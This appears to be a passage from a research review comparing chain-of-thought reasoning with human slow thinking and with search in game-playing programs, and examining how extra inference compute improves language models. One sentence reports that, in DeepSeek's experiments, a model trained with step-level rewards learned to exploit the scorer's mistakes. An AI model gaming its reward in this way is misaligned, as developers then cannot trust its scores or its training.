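In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to prefer either fast or slow answers. Their training set had 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive answer and a deliberate one. They matched the two types of answers for length, at 82 and 84 tokens on average, so that the models wouldn't just learn to write more or less.

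The slow versions did better on all six arithmetic tests and most symbolic ones, while the fast versions did better on all five common-sense tests. With one training method, for example, the slow Llama scored 89.9 percent on a set of addition and subtraction problems, compared with 80.8 percent for the fast one. On StrategyQA, which asks questions that combine several everyday facts, the slow version scored 60.9 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the fast one.

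This evidence for two kinds of thinking is weaker than it looks. The fast Llama improved on the original model's common-sense scores by at most 2.4 points. Some of the slow versions' answers that were marked wrong were sensible. Asked what a kindergarten teacher does before nap time, a slow model chose "encourage quiet behavior" instead of the expected "tell a story". Sprague and colleagues had found that reasoning steps improved the StrategyQA scores of 10 of the 14 models they tested. The slow versions also hedged more, so their lower scores may reflect a cautious style rather than the use of steps.

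Ziabari and colleagues also trained seven versions of a model on mixtures of fast and slow answers. Accuracy changed smoothly from one mixture to the next. This is consistent with fast and slow thinking differing in degree, although changing the style of a model's training answers is not the same as giving it much more room to reason.

Stronger evidence of harm comes from tasks that people do worse when they think aloud. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Liu and colleagues used psychology research on such tasks to look for failures in models. Written steps lowered the models' performance on three of them: judging whether new strings of letters fit a pattern seen only in examples, recognising a face among similar ones, and learning categories that have exceptions.

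People can pick up a pattern in letter strings without being able to state it, and *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that explaining their choices disrupts this ability. When it reasons in writing, a model may likewise replace a good overall impression with a crude rule it can state. But the study found limits to this explanation when applying it to tests of implicit bias.

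The effect of reasoning also varies across physical tasks. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 controlled agents that had to perceive their surroundings, plan and move. Thinking before each action improved the agents' perception and planning, but made them less successful at aligning themselves precisely and navigating. Similarly, the experienced golfers played worse when they attended to their swing.

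### Serial computation or slow thinking

Much of this evidence fits both descriptions, because long arithmetic is slow for people and also requires serial computation in machines. Tasks that people do step by step but a network can do in parallel are more informative.

A person checking whether a long word is a palindrome compares the letters one pair at a time, whereas a transformer can compare all the pairs at once. If written steps help by adding rounds of calculation, they should help little here. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested two recent open models on tasks involving individual characters, with thinking on and off. Gemma4-31B scored about the same either way, and Qwen3.6-27B did worse at palindromes with thinking on. Gemma had little room to improve because its scores were already close to the maximum, but that can't explain Qwen's decline.

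Slow thinking should also help people notice when a source is unreliable. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave models sources with either valid or impossible statistics. Three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B treated the two almost identically, whether or not they could think first. Spotting an impossible statistic may take a little calculation, so the result doesn't clearly support the serial explanation. But it counts against the idea that deliberation generally corrects a careless first judgment.

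Some results favour the psychological description instead. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found that thinking improved the labelling of fine-grained emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons, though it often lowered scores on simpler judgments of sentiment. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense puzzles, extended thinking helped models interpret what someone meant in a social situation, apparently by letting them reconsider a literal reading. It hurt on some puzzles about everyday physics, where the model sometimes abandoned a correct first answer. Neither emotions nor social meaning seems to require a long series of dependent calculations, and reconsidering a first impression is what psychologists expected slow thinking to do.

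The serial explanation also can't explain by itself why written steps make judgments of letter strings worse, because it implies only that the steps are unnecessary. One has to add that each step is another chance to make an error, a possibility that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) discusses in a review of research on overlong reasoning. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found their examples by starting from human psychology, but the research they used, on thinking aloud, doesn't depend on there being exactly two kinds of thought.

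Stories about what people believe are a harder case. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* tested nine models on three sets of questions about such stories. In the most demanding set, HiToM, people move an object between containers and sometimes deceive each other, and the model has to work out what one person thinks another believes, up to four levels deep. Following the story is much like following the cups, so written steps should help.

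Asking for short step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 66.5 to 72.3 percent and Qwen3-32B's from 52.5 to 64.7 percent. But DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 54.9 percent, and OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 percent at its lowest effort setting and 69.3 percent at its highest. On the other two sets, reasoning models did slightly better than their non-reasoning counterparts on one and slightly worse on the other.

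Part of the decline on HiToM may be an artefact of the test setup. The researchers capped most answers at 2,048 tokens, and R1's errors were most common in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where the cap would cut them off. R1's score also rose to 69.1 percent when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options. The results are therefore only weak evidence that long reasoning makes models worse at understanding people.

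Serial computation explains the large gains better than the psychological description of fast and slow thinking does. It explains why the gains are concentrated in mathematics and symbolic tasks, why ordinary programs are even better at executing a plan, and why filler text is a poor substitute for written steps. The psychological description better explains some smaller gains and some kinds of cases where written steps make answers worse.

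If the complexity conjectures hold, no amount of training will let a network with a fixed number of layers answer a long enough serial problem without intermediate steps. This gives forecasters a firmer basis for exclusivity (the claim that some tasks can be done only by slow thinking) in machines than in people.

The same reasoning gives less support to premise 5, which requires gains on a broad range of tasks. Some long tasks don't require a long chain of dependent steps. Checking a thousand contracts for a missing clause takes a person weeks, but a thousand copies of a model could each check one at the same time. Less of a long proof can be split up this way, because each result depends on earlier ones.

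The theorems also give no date for a jump, since they apply to GPT-2 as much as to any later transformer.

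## What search added to game-playing programs

Forecasters who expected slow thinking to transform language models often pointed to games, where programs had gained a great deal from looking ahead before they moved. The comparison is still common. For example, the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) relates neural networks to System 1 and planning to System 2. Games also provide measurements of how much a program gains from search, which the theorems about written steps do not.

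### How a network and a search work together

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play Go, has a neural network that takes in a board and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program could play the most probable move, much as a language model can answer immediately. Instead it uses a method called Monte Carlo tree search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the method in detail.

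The search consists of many short simulations. In each one, the program follows moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. It runs the network once on that position and uses the result to update its estimate of every move that led there. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then chose a move to play, favouring those it had explored most.

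At each branch, the program follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached so far through that move. U is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. It is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.

Suppose, for simplicity, that U equals P / (1 + N). The network gives move A a probability P of 0.6 and move B 0.2. After nine tries (N = 9), A has an average evaluation of 0.45, so its total is 0.45 + 0.06 = 0.51. After one try (N = 1), B has an evaluation of 0.55, so its total is 0.55 + 0.10 = 0.65. The next simulation therefore explores B, although the network gave A a higher probability.

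Chess and Go programs used search before they learned to judge positions. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) recounts that early chess programs, and later IBM's Deep Blue, combined search with handwritten rules for judging positions. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned to judge positions instead of relying on such rules. The breakthrough came when developers improved the fast part, judging positions, in programs that already had the slow part, search, whereas forecasters expected the reverse order for language models.

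### Expert iteration

Search can also improve the network itself. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, based a training method called expert iteration openly on dual-process theory. They observed that people learning a board game use intuition to choose which lines to analyse, and that repeated analysis improves their intuition. In their method, the network is the apprentice and the tree search is the expert:

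1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how much it favours each move.
3. Training adjusts the apprentice to predict those preferences from the position alone.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next searches, and the cycle repeats.

Anthony and colleagues tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. They began with a plain tree search that used no network and ran 10,000 simulations per move. A network trained on about 400,000 of the search's moves won 87 of 162 games against it without looking ahead. When they added the network to the search, the combination beat the plain search in 97 percent of games. The network made the search about twice as slow, but a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56 percent of games against the original.

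After more cycles, apprentices playing without search became stronger than experts from earlier in training. The final program won 75.3 percent of its games against MoHex 1.0, a version of the leading Hex program, when each ran 10,000 simulations per move.

Silver and colleagues independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero and used roughly 100,000 times as much training computation. The program started from random play. After 36 hours of training it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

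Expert iteration works much like De Neys's account of human practice, in which answers that once took deliberation become intuitive. In each cycle, the network learned to find some Hex moves that only search could find before, so a list of search-only moves would have kept going out of date. Search still played better than the network alone, because each new search started from a better network.

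### Ratings with and without search

Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent has about a 75 percent chance of winning. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero in a tournament with five seconds per move, and rated its network playing the most probable move without search. Ruoss and colleagues compared two chess programs, AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero, with and without search, using 400 simulations per move for the search. They also tested a version that used the part of the network that evaluates positions.

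| Program | Most probable move | Position judgments only | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | Not reported | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Under the usual Elo formula, AlphaGo Zero's gain of 2,130 points would make the full program a favourite by about 200,000 to 1 over the version without search. No match could confirm those odds directly, so the estimate depends on games against programs of intermediate strength.

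The gains in chess were only 566 and 693 points. AlphaGo Zero may have gained more partly because it searched more. At the speed of its training games, five seconds would allow 20,000 simulations, although its final network was larger and probably slower. Ratings from separate tournaments in different games also aren't on a common scale, so a forecaster can't use these figures to estimate a typical gain.

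The Go figure measures only what search added during play, but the network had already gained much of its strength by learning from earlier searches. Silver and colleagues found that a newer network design also added more than 600 points to the program with search, and that combining two networks into one added about another 600.

AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly during training, but it didn't learn skills in the order people do. It learned to read ladders, long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, much later than human beginners do, possibly because a ladder is a long series of dependent steps, which is hard for a network with a fixed number of layers.

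### Twenty seconds of poker

Poker is a closer precedent for language models, because poker developers had made their models larger for years before they added much search. Brown recalls that the annual competition between poker programs became a contest to build bigger models. In 2015 his program, Claudico, lost to four leading professionals over 80,000 hands. Its successor, Libratus, recalculated its strategy during each hand and became the first program to beat top players at two-player, no-limit Texas hold'em.

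Brown has said in talks that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making its model 100,000 times larger. Notes to the Latent Space interview give a lower figure of 1,000 to 10,000 times. His lecture slides cite Brown and Sandholm's 2017 paper, *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, for the poker comparison.

The "model" in that work is a strategy, not a neural network. The program calculates it in advance for a simplified version of poker, where it sorts similar hands into groups called buckets and plays every hand in a bucket the same way. A larger model has more buckets. Search then works out a more detailed strategy for the part of the game the players have reached.

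Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability, which is how much more a strategy loses to a perfect opponent than ideal play would. The unit is a thousandth of the big blind, a compulsory bet, per hand. Their results for three simplified games, using the version of search that did best with the smallest model, were:

| Game | Smallest model | Largest model | Smallest model with search |
|---|---|---|---|
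| Small flop hold'em | 88.7 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 41.4 | 49.1 |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 345.5 | 113.3 |

In the two flop games, the largest model had 150 times as many buckets as the smallest, and adding search helped slightly less than that increase in size. In turn hold'em, making the model 100 times larger only halved exploitability, while adding search cut it by five-sixths. If every further hundredfold increase also halved exploitability, a model without search would have to be about 180,000 times larger to match that reduction.

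That is close to Brown's figure and may be how it arose, but it extends the trend far beyond the sizes in the table. With about 276,000 times as many buckets as the smallest model, every situation in turn hold'em would have its own bucket, removing the simplification that caused most of the losses. At some point, exploitability would therefore have to fall much faster than the trend implies. Brown's figure is good evidence that search greatly helped poker programs, but a poor guide to how much model size search can replace elsewhere.

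Poker also needed its own kind of search. A Go program can analyse the current board on its own because both players see everything. In poker, the best play also depends on what the opponent could have gained by acting differently earlier in the hand. The simplest form of search assumes that the opponent has been following the precalculated strategy. This form usually worked well, but it raised exploitability from 41 to 397 when used with the largest model in large flop hold'em. Brown told Imbue, an AI company, in 2023 that the methods used in poker and Go were "always relatively domain specific", and that a truly general method could unlock a lot of potential.

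### The exchange rate in Hex

The most careful measurement of what search adds comes from Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex on boards of various sizes, then varied the size of the search tree on the largest board from 1 position to 512.

For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program could use about 15 times less inference compute and play equally well. Since 15 is about 10 to the power of 1.2, 1.2 orders of magnitude of inference compute replaced one of training compute. If T is training compute and S is search compute per move, programs of equal strength have about the same value of

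log₁₀ T + 0.85 log₁₀ S.

A program that examines 150 positions per move should play about as well as one that examines 10 but had ten times as much training. Aschenbrenner later applied this rate, 15 times as much search for ten times as much training, to language models.

The formula holds only over a limited range, because a program that examines one position cannot search any less, and the benefit of a larger tree eventually levels off. Going from 1 position to 512 is an increase of 2.7 orders of magnitude. By Jones's rate, that is equivalent to about 2.3 orders of magnitude of training, or a factor of 200, which is large but far below Brown's figure for poker.

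Jones had expected inference to take much less compute than training, and was surprised that compute used for one could so easily replace compute used for the other. Jones thinks this is probably because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across every position that might arise. Which takes less compute overall depends on how much the program is used, because training happens once and search runs at every move.

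Performance also rose smoothly with compute. Jones had looked for sudden spikes, which might mean that a program had grasped some key idea, but found none. Once programs began to improve, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points until they approached perfect play. A program with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time. Jones noted that the odds would be the same if the player with twice the compute drew twice as many random numbers and the highest number won.

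Even if performance improves smoothly with more search, it can jump when a developer adds a lot of search at once. Switching from searching 1 position per move to 512 would give the equivalent of 200 times more training.

Search also needed a competent network, and Brown said the same of extra thinking in language models. In tests where programs examined 64 positions per move, those with too little training still played no better than random.

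It is unclear how far Jones's results extend to other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that strength rises similarly with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, another game of lining up pieces. But *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero fell well below the curve fitted to those two games. Their networks may have been too small for the amount of training, or the curve may not apply to larger games.

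### Strong chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of search a network could gain through training. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, the strongest chess program at the time, evaluate every legal move in each position. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, to predict those evaluations. The program runs the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 in total, and plays the move with the best predicted evaluation, without exploring what might happen next.

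This program reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers.

This is a problem for exclusivity, because people usually have to think through difficult chess puzzles move by move, but this network solved most of them without searching. However, it was trained on the results of about 8,864 days of search by Stockfish, so much of the slow work had happened before the game began.

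Search also kept an advantage. In a tournament between programs, the network was rated 2299, and Stockfish was rated 2711 under the time limit it had used to produce the training data. Enlarging the network from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, but then doubling its size added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues were unsure whether a larger network would close the gap. Making a small network deeper without adding parameters stopped helping at about 16 layers, so depth was not the only limit.

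The rating against people also calls for some caution, because the program had some help from search in finishing games it was already winning. The network often had several winning moves to choose from and could switch between plans without finishing the game. When its five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99 percent, the program consulted Stockfish and, if Stockfish agreed, played Stockfish's choice among them. Its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299, perhaps because they punished its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

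Better design can give the network itself still more ability. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) explains that the Leela Chess Zero team aimed for playing strength rather than a close copy of a search program. Ruoss and colleagues report that the team's networks outperformed their own at a similar size and with less computation. The gain from adding search to a model therefore depends on how much the model has already learned in training.

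### From games to language models

A Go program can compute exactly which board will follow each move, play thousands of games with little computation, and determine the winner from the rules. Few tasks for language models are like this. A model drafting a business plan can't simulate the company's next five years, and no rule determines whether the plan is good. Mathematics problems with known answers are an intermediate case, because a program can check the final answer but not whether a half-finished argument is promising.

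DeepSeek's researchers ran into this difficulty when they tried a form of expert iteration on a language model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). They had the model divide its answers into steps and used tree search to explore different continuations. A second model, the value model, estimated how promising each partial answer was. They then trained both models on the results and planned to repeat the cycle.

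One obstacle was the number of possible continuations. With 30 legal moves per position, ten moves of chess can be played in about 600 trillion ways. A language model that chooses from 100,000 tokens has 10 to the power of 50 ways to write ten tokens. Most are nonsense the model would never write, but there are still far too many sensible ones to search. The researchers limited how many continuations the search could explore from each point, and the search then tended to get stuck on answers that were better only than similar ones.

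The value model was the other obstacle. The search depended on it at every step, but training it to judge partial answers accurately was hard, and without accurate judgments the cycle could not keep improving. The researchers had similar trouble when they tried to reward individual reasoning steps. Steps were hard to define and to check for correctness, and the model being trained learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

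The researchers rewarded correct final answers instead. The resulting model learned to try an approach and backtrack when it was failing, within one chain of thought. This is a kind of search, but it has no separate tree or value model. The researchers reported that tree search could improve a language model's answers when a trained value model was already available, and said that their failure did not rule out using it in training.

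Later work had more success on a small scale. *DeepSearch* (2025) added tree search to the reinforcement learning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model averaged 62.95 percent on a set of mathematics tests, a record for its size, and its training took 5.7 times fewer GPU hours. This result doesn't show that the method would have worked on DeepSeek's main model, which had 671 billion parameters.

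Formal proof suits tree search better because it has most of the features of a game. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, accepts or rejects each step and shows what remains to be proved, and a finished proof counts as a clear win. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's approach to Lean, using a network to propose steps, a search to explore them, and the proofs it found as training material. In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and, together with a separate geometry program, reached silver-medal standard. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

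A year later, OpenAI's reasoning model reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language, so a formal game was not necessary. Results from games had correctly suggested that language models could benefit from much more computation before answering. But DeepSeek first got large gains through training that produced longer chains of thought, not by copying the tree search used in Go. The trade-off rates between training and search in Hex and poker came from programs with exact rules to search over, so a forecaster has no reason to expect the same rates in a language model.

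## What extra inference compute buys in language models

A language model can use extra inference compute in sequence, by writing a longer chain of thought or revising an earlier answer, or in parallel, by answering the same question many times. A vote or a checker, such as a set of tests for a program, then selects one of the parallel answers.

With a perfect checker, one right answer is enough. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

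1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 tries, and is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000 tries. Voting is more demanding because the right answer has to be the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 20 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

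Snell, Lee and colleagues compared several of these methods on competition mathematics in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), shortly before the first reasoning models came out. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2, which they had to train to revise its answers because prompting alone did not produce useful revisions. They also trained a second model to score each step of a solution. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often PaLM 2 solved them in 2,048 tries.

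The researchers expected revision to suit easier problems, where a first attempt is usually close. For harder problems, which may need a different approach, they expected fresh attempts or a search guided by the step scores to work better. Choosing the method by difficulty beat the standard approach of sampling many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, and it used about a quarter of the compute. That figure excludes the compute needed to estimate each problem's difficulty.

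Snell and colleagues also tested whether extra inference could replace a larger model. With total compute held equal, the smaller model beat one about 14 times larger on problems the smaller model could already solve some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little, and a larger model was the better use of compute. This may be because, by the formula above, even a great many tries will rarely succeed if p is close to zero.

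### A straight line on a logarithmic scale

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* describes one as plotting accuracy against the compute used for training after pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), and the other as plotting it against inference compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor.

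The points in each chart lie close to a straight line. Within the range shown, accuracy A therefore depends on compute C roughly as

A = a + b log₁₀ C,

where b is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in compute adds. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), reads the inference chart as a rise from about 20 to 80 percent for 100 times the compute, which makes b about 30. Going from 20 to 50 percent takes ten times the compute, and going from 50 to 80 takes ten times as much again.

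Ord found a similar slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on another version of the AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI. Other combinations of model and test have flatter slopes or level off below 80 percent. All of these lines must eventually flatten because no score can exceed 100 percent.

One reason for the straight line may be that longer tasks need more tokens. *More compute, more capability* (AISI, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined 289 software and cybersecurity tasks and recorded the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each one. That number rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, though with a lot of variation. Each increase in the token budget therefore brings longer tasks within reach. If the tasks in a test are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale of tokens needed, each tenfold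 increase in the budget adds about the same number of solved tasks. The average score then follows a straight line, even if each task has a sharp threshold.

This also means that spending on tokens can rise for two reasons. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on a given task from taking on larger tasks, which also cost more when people do them. It suggests that only some of the advances of 2025, probably including the gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad, came from using much more compute relative to human cost.

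### Where the curves level off

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five tests with far larger token budgets than most evaluations allow. The models could submit an answer, then refine it or try something else. In half of the runs, they received feedback after each submission, either whether it was right or what it scored. The table gives the average gain from raising the usual token budget to the study's limit. The last column converts each gain to a rate per tenfold increase in budget, to make the tests easier to compare.

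| Test | Usual budget | Study's limit | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
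| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench seems to gain little only because its budget rose by just over a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and about 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

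The plateau also depends on the model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving with larger budgets. In AISI's set of 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, and about 8 percent of the tasks required at least 10 million. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, on fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also cites MirrorCode, which tests whether models can rebuild existing programs. A recent model used up to a billion tokens on it to make progress that earlier models could not.

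In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argued that single scores hide both what models can do and how dangerous they might be. He proposed that evaluators publish curves of performance against compute. The Transcript Desk's interview with him, *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, raises the case of a developer that caps a model at $10 of inference, although a user could spend $1,000 by combining many queries. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that a score at a fixed level of spending is less useful when scores keep rising at high levels of spending.

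Feedback accounts for part of the gains. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they were not. Users usually have no answer key, so the smaller figure is closer to the gain they would get. AISI likewise concludes that compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

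### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

McFadyen and colleagues' curves can't fall, because they show the best score a run has reached so far, even if the model later replaces a right answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers.

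A single reply can also be too long. McFadyen and colleagues limited the reasoning in each reply to 16,000 tokens because earlier work had found that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam peaked at that length. Yet models kept improving on the same test up to a total of 5 million tokens when they could spread them over many replies. So when one way of using more compute stops helping or lowers accuracy, other ways may still help.

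Several other studies have found that too much reasoning hurts performance. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) cites two of them. In one, DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought had an optimal length, beyond which the model dwelt on old ideas instead of exploring new ones. In the other, on inverse scaling, Gema and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the reasoning got longer.

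Longer reasoning also does harm when the model runs out of tokens before it answers. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B with the model it was trained from. Reinforcement learning had made its answers longer, and with a limit of about 2,000 tokens it finished only 65 percent of them, compared with 98 percent for the original model.

### Training or longer answers

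A reasoning model has had more training than its base model and also generates more text. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), tried to separate the two effects with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. He treated Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reasoning model and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its base.

Ord plotted the reasoning model's scores at several lengths of reasoning and drew a line through them. The base model's score fell below this line. The vertical gap at the base model's own answer length shows how much training added without any extra writing. The rest of the improvement lies along the line and comes from longer answers. He did this for MATH level 5 (hard school competition problems), GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) and a mock version of the AIME:

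| Test | Points from training | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest chains of thought were about 30 times the length of the base model's answers, and scores rose about 19 points for each tenfold increase in length. If Claude 3.7's true base was better than the version Ord used, training contributed even less than the table shows. The straight line may exaggerate the result on the mock AIME, where scores neared the limits of the scale, but Ord found that training still accounted for much the smaller part of the gain with any S-shaped curve.

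Anson Ho and Arden Berg had earlier used the same Claude models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), and found a roughly even split between the gains from training and from extended thinking. They estimated how much more pretraining compute a base model would have needed to match a reasoning model. For early reasoning models, they estimated about ten times as much, though individual estimates for the Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times. They then divided this gain by comparing Claude 3.7 with extended thinking on and off. The gain from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 without thinking, which they credited to training, was about as large as the gain from turning thinking on.

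Much of the disagreement is about how to count the tokens a model writes with thinking off. Even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5. Ho and Berg mentioned this as a source of uncertainty but still attributed the resulting gain to training, whereas Ord attributed it to longer reasoning. Ord also measured gains in percentage points, while Ho and Berg measured them in equivalent training compute. Ord's method isolates the effect of length better, but both results depend on a guess about which model was the base.

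Ord's split estimates how the trained model would score at the old reasoning length. It doesn't show that longer reasoning alone would have produced most of the gain, because that would require an estimate of the base model's score at the new length. According to an earlier essay from Epoch AI, models such as the original GPT-4 got sharply diminishing returns when users asked them to think for longer. The 28-point gain on MATH therefore needed both the training, which made long reasoning useful, and the extra tokens. Ord agrees that making longer reasoning productive may be the most important thing reinforcement learning has done for language models.

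### The price of more reinforcement learning

In his second essay, Ord compares the slopes of the two o1 charts. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy on the AIME from about 33 to 66 percent, which is about half the slope for inference. At half the slope, the same improvement takes twice as many orders of magnitude, so Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

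Small errors in reading the charts change the estimate a lot. If each hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning added exactly 33 points, a gain of 60 points would take about 4,000 times as much reinforcement learning, not 10,000 times.

The poor rate hardly mattered at first, because developers had spent so little on reinforcement learning. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in that spending raises the total training bill from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, and improves the model as much as tripling the length of every answer would. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, as it seemed to for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total bill by 5.5.

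Ord concluded in October 2025 that the period when reinforcement learning could improve models with little compute was nearly over. He estimated that an improvement the size of one GPT generation would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. His estimate assumes that 1,000 times more inference compute is worth 100 times more pretraining compute. At Jones's exchange rate for Hex, about 225 times more inference compute would be enough to match that pretraining increase, which would reduce the million to about 50,000, still a huge increase.

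Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains come largely with longer outputs, but treats the 10,000 figure with caution because it rests on a few points from charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one study of much smaller training runs, a newer method had more than twice the slope of a standard one.

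Epoch AI's other objection is that high inference costs may not last. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found yearly declines in the same range across tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI cautions that test scores may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but can be unreliable elsewhere.

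Ord and Epoch AI could both be right about costs, because Ord is concerned with the best performance available at a given time and Epoch AI with how quickly that performance becomes cheap. A forecaster needs Ord's costs to predict when an ability will first appear, and Epoch AI's to predict when it will be widely used.

Ord also suggested that developers may no longer be able to turn more compute into more intelligence, only into more time to think. McFadyen and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this. With the same budgets, later models solved more tasks than earlier ones on all six tests in that comparison, with the largest gains on FrontierMath and the hacking challenges. But the comparison doesn't show whether these gains came from more training compute, better methods or better data.

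### New ability or old ability drawn out

Reinforcement learning resembles adding a missing part if it gives a model new abilities. But it may only make the model use existing abilities more often, in which case the base model already had something like slow thinking and used it unreliably.

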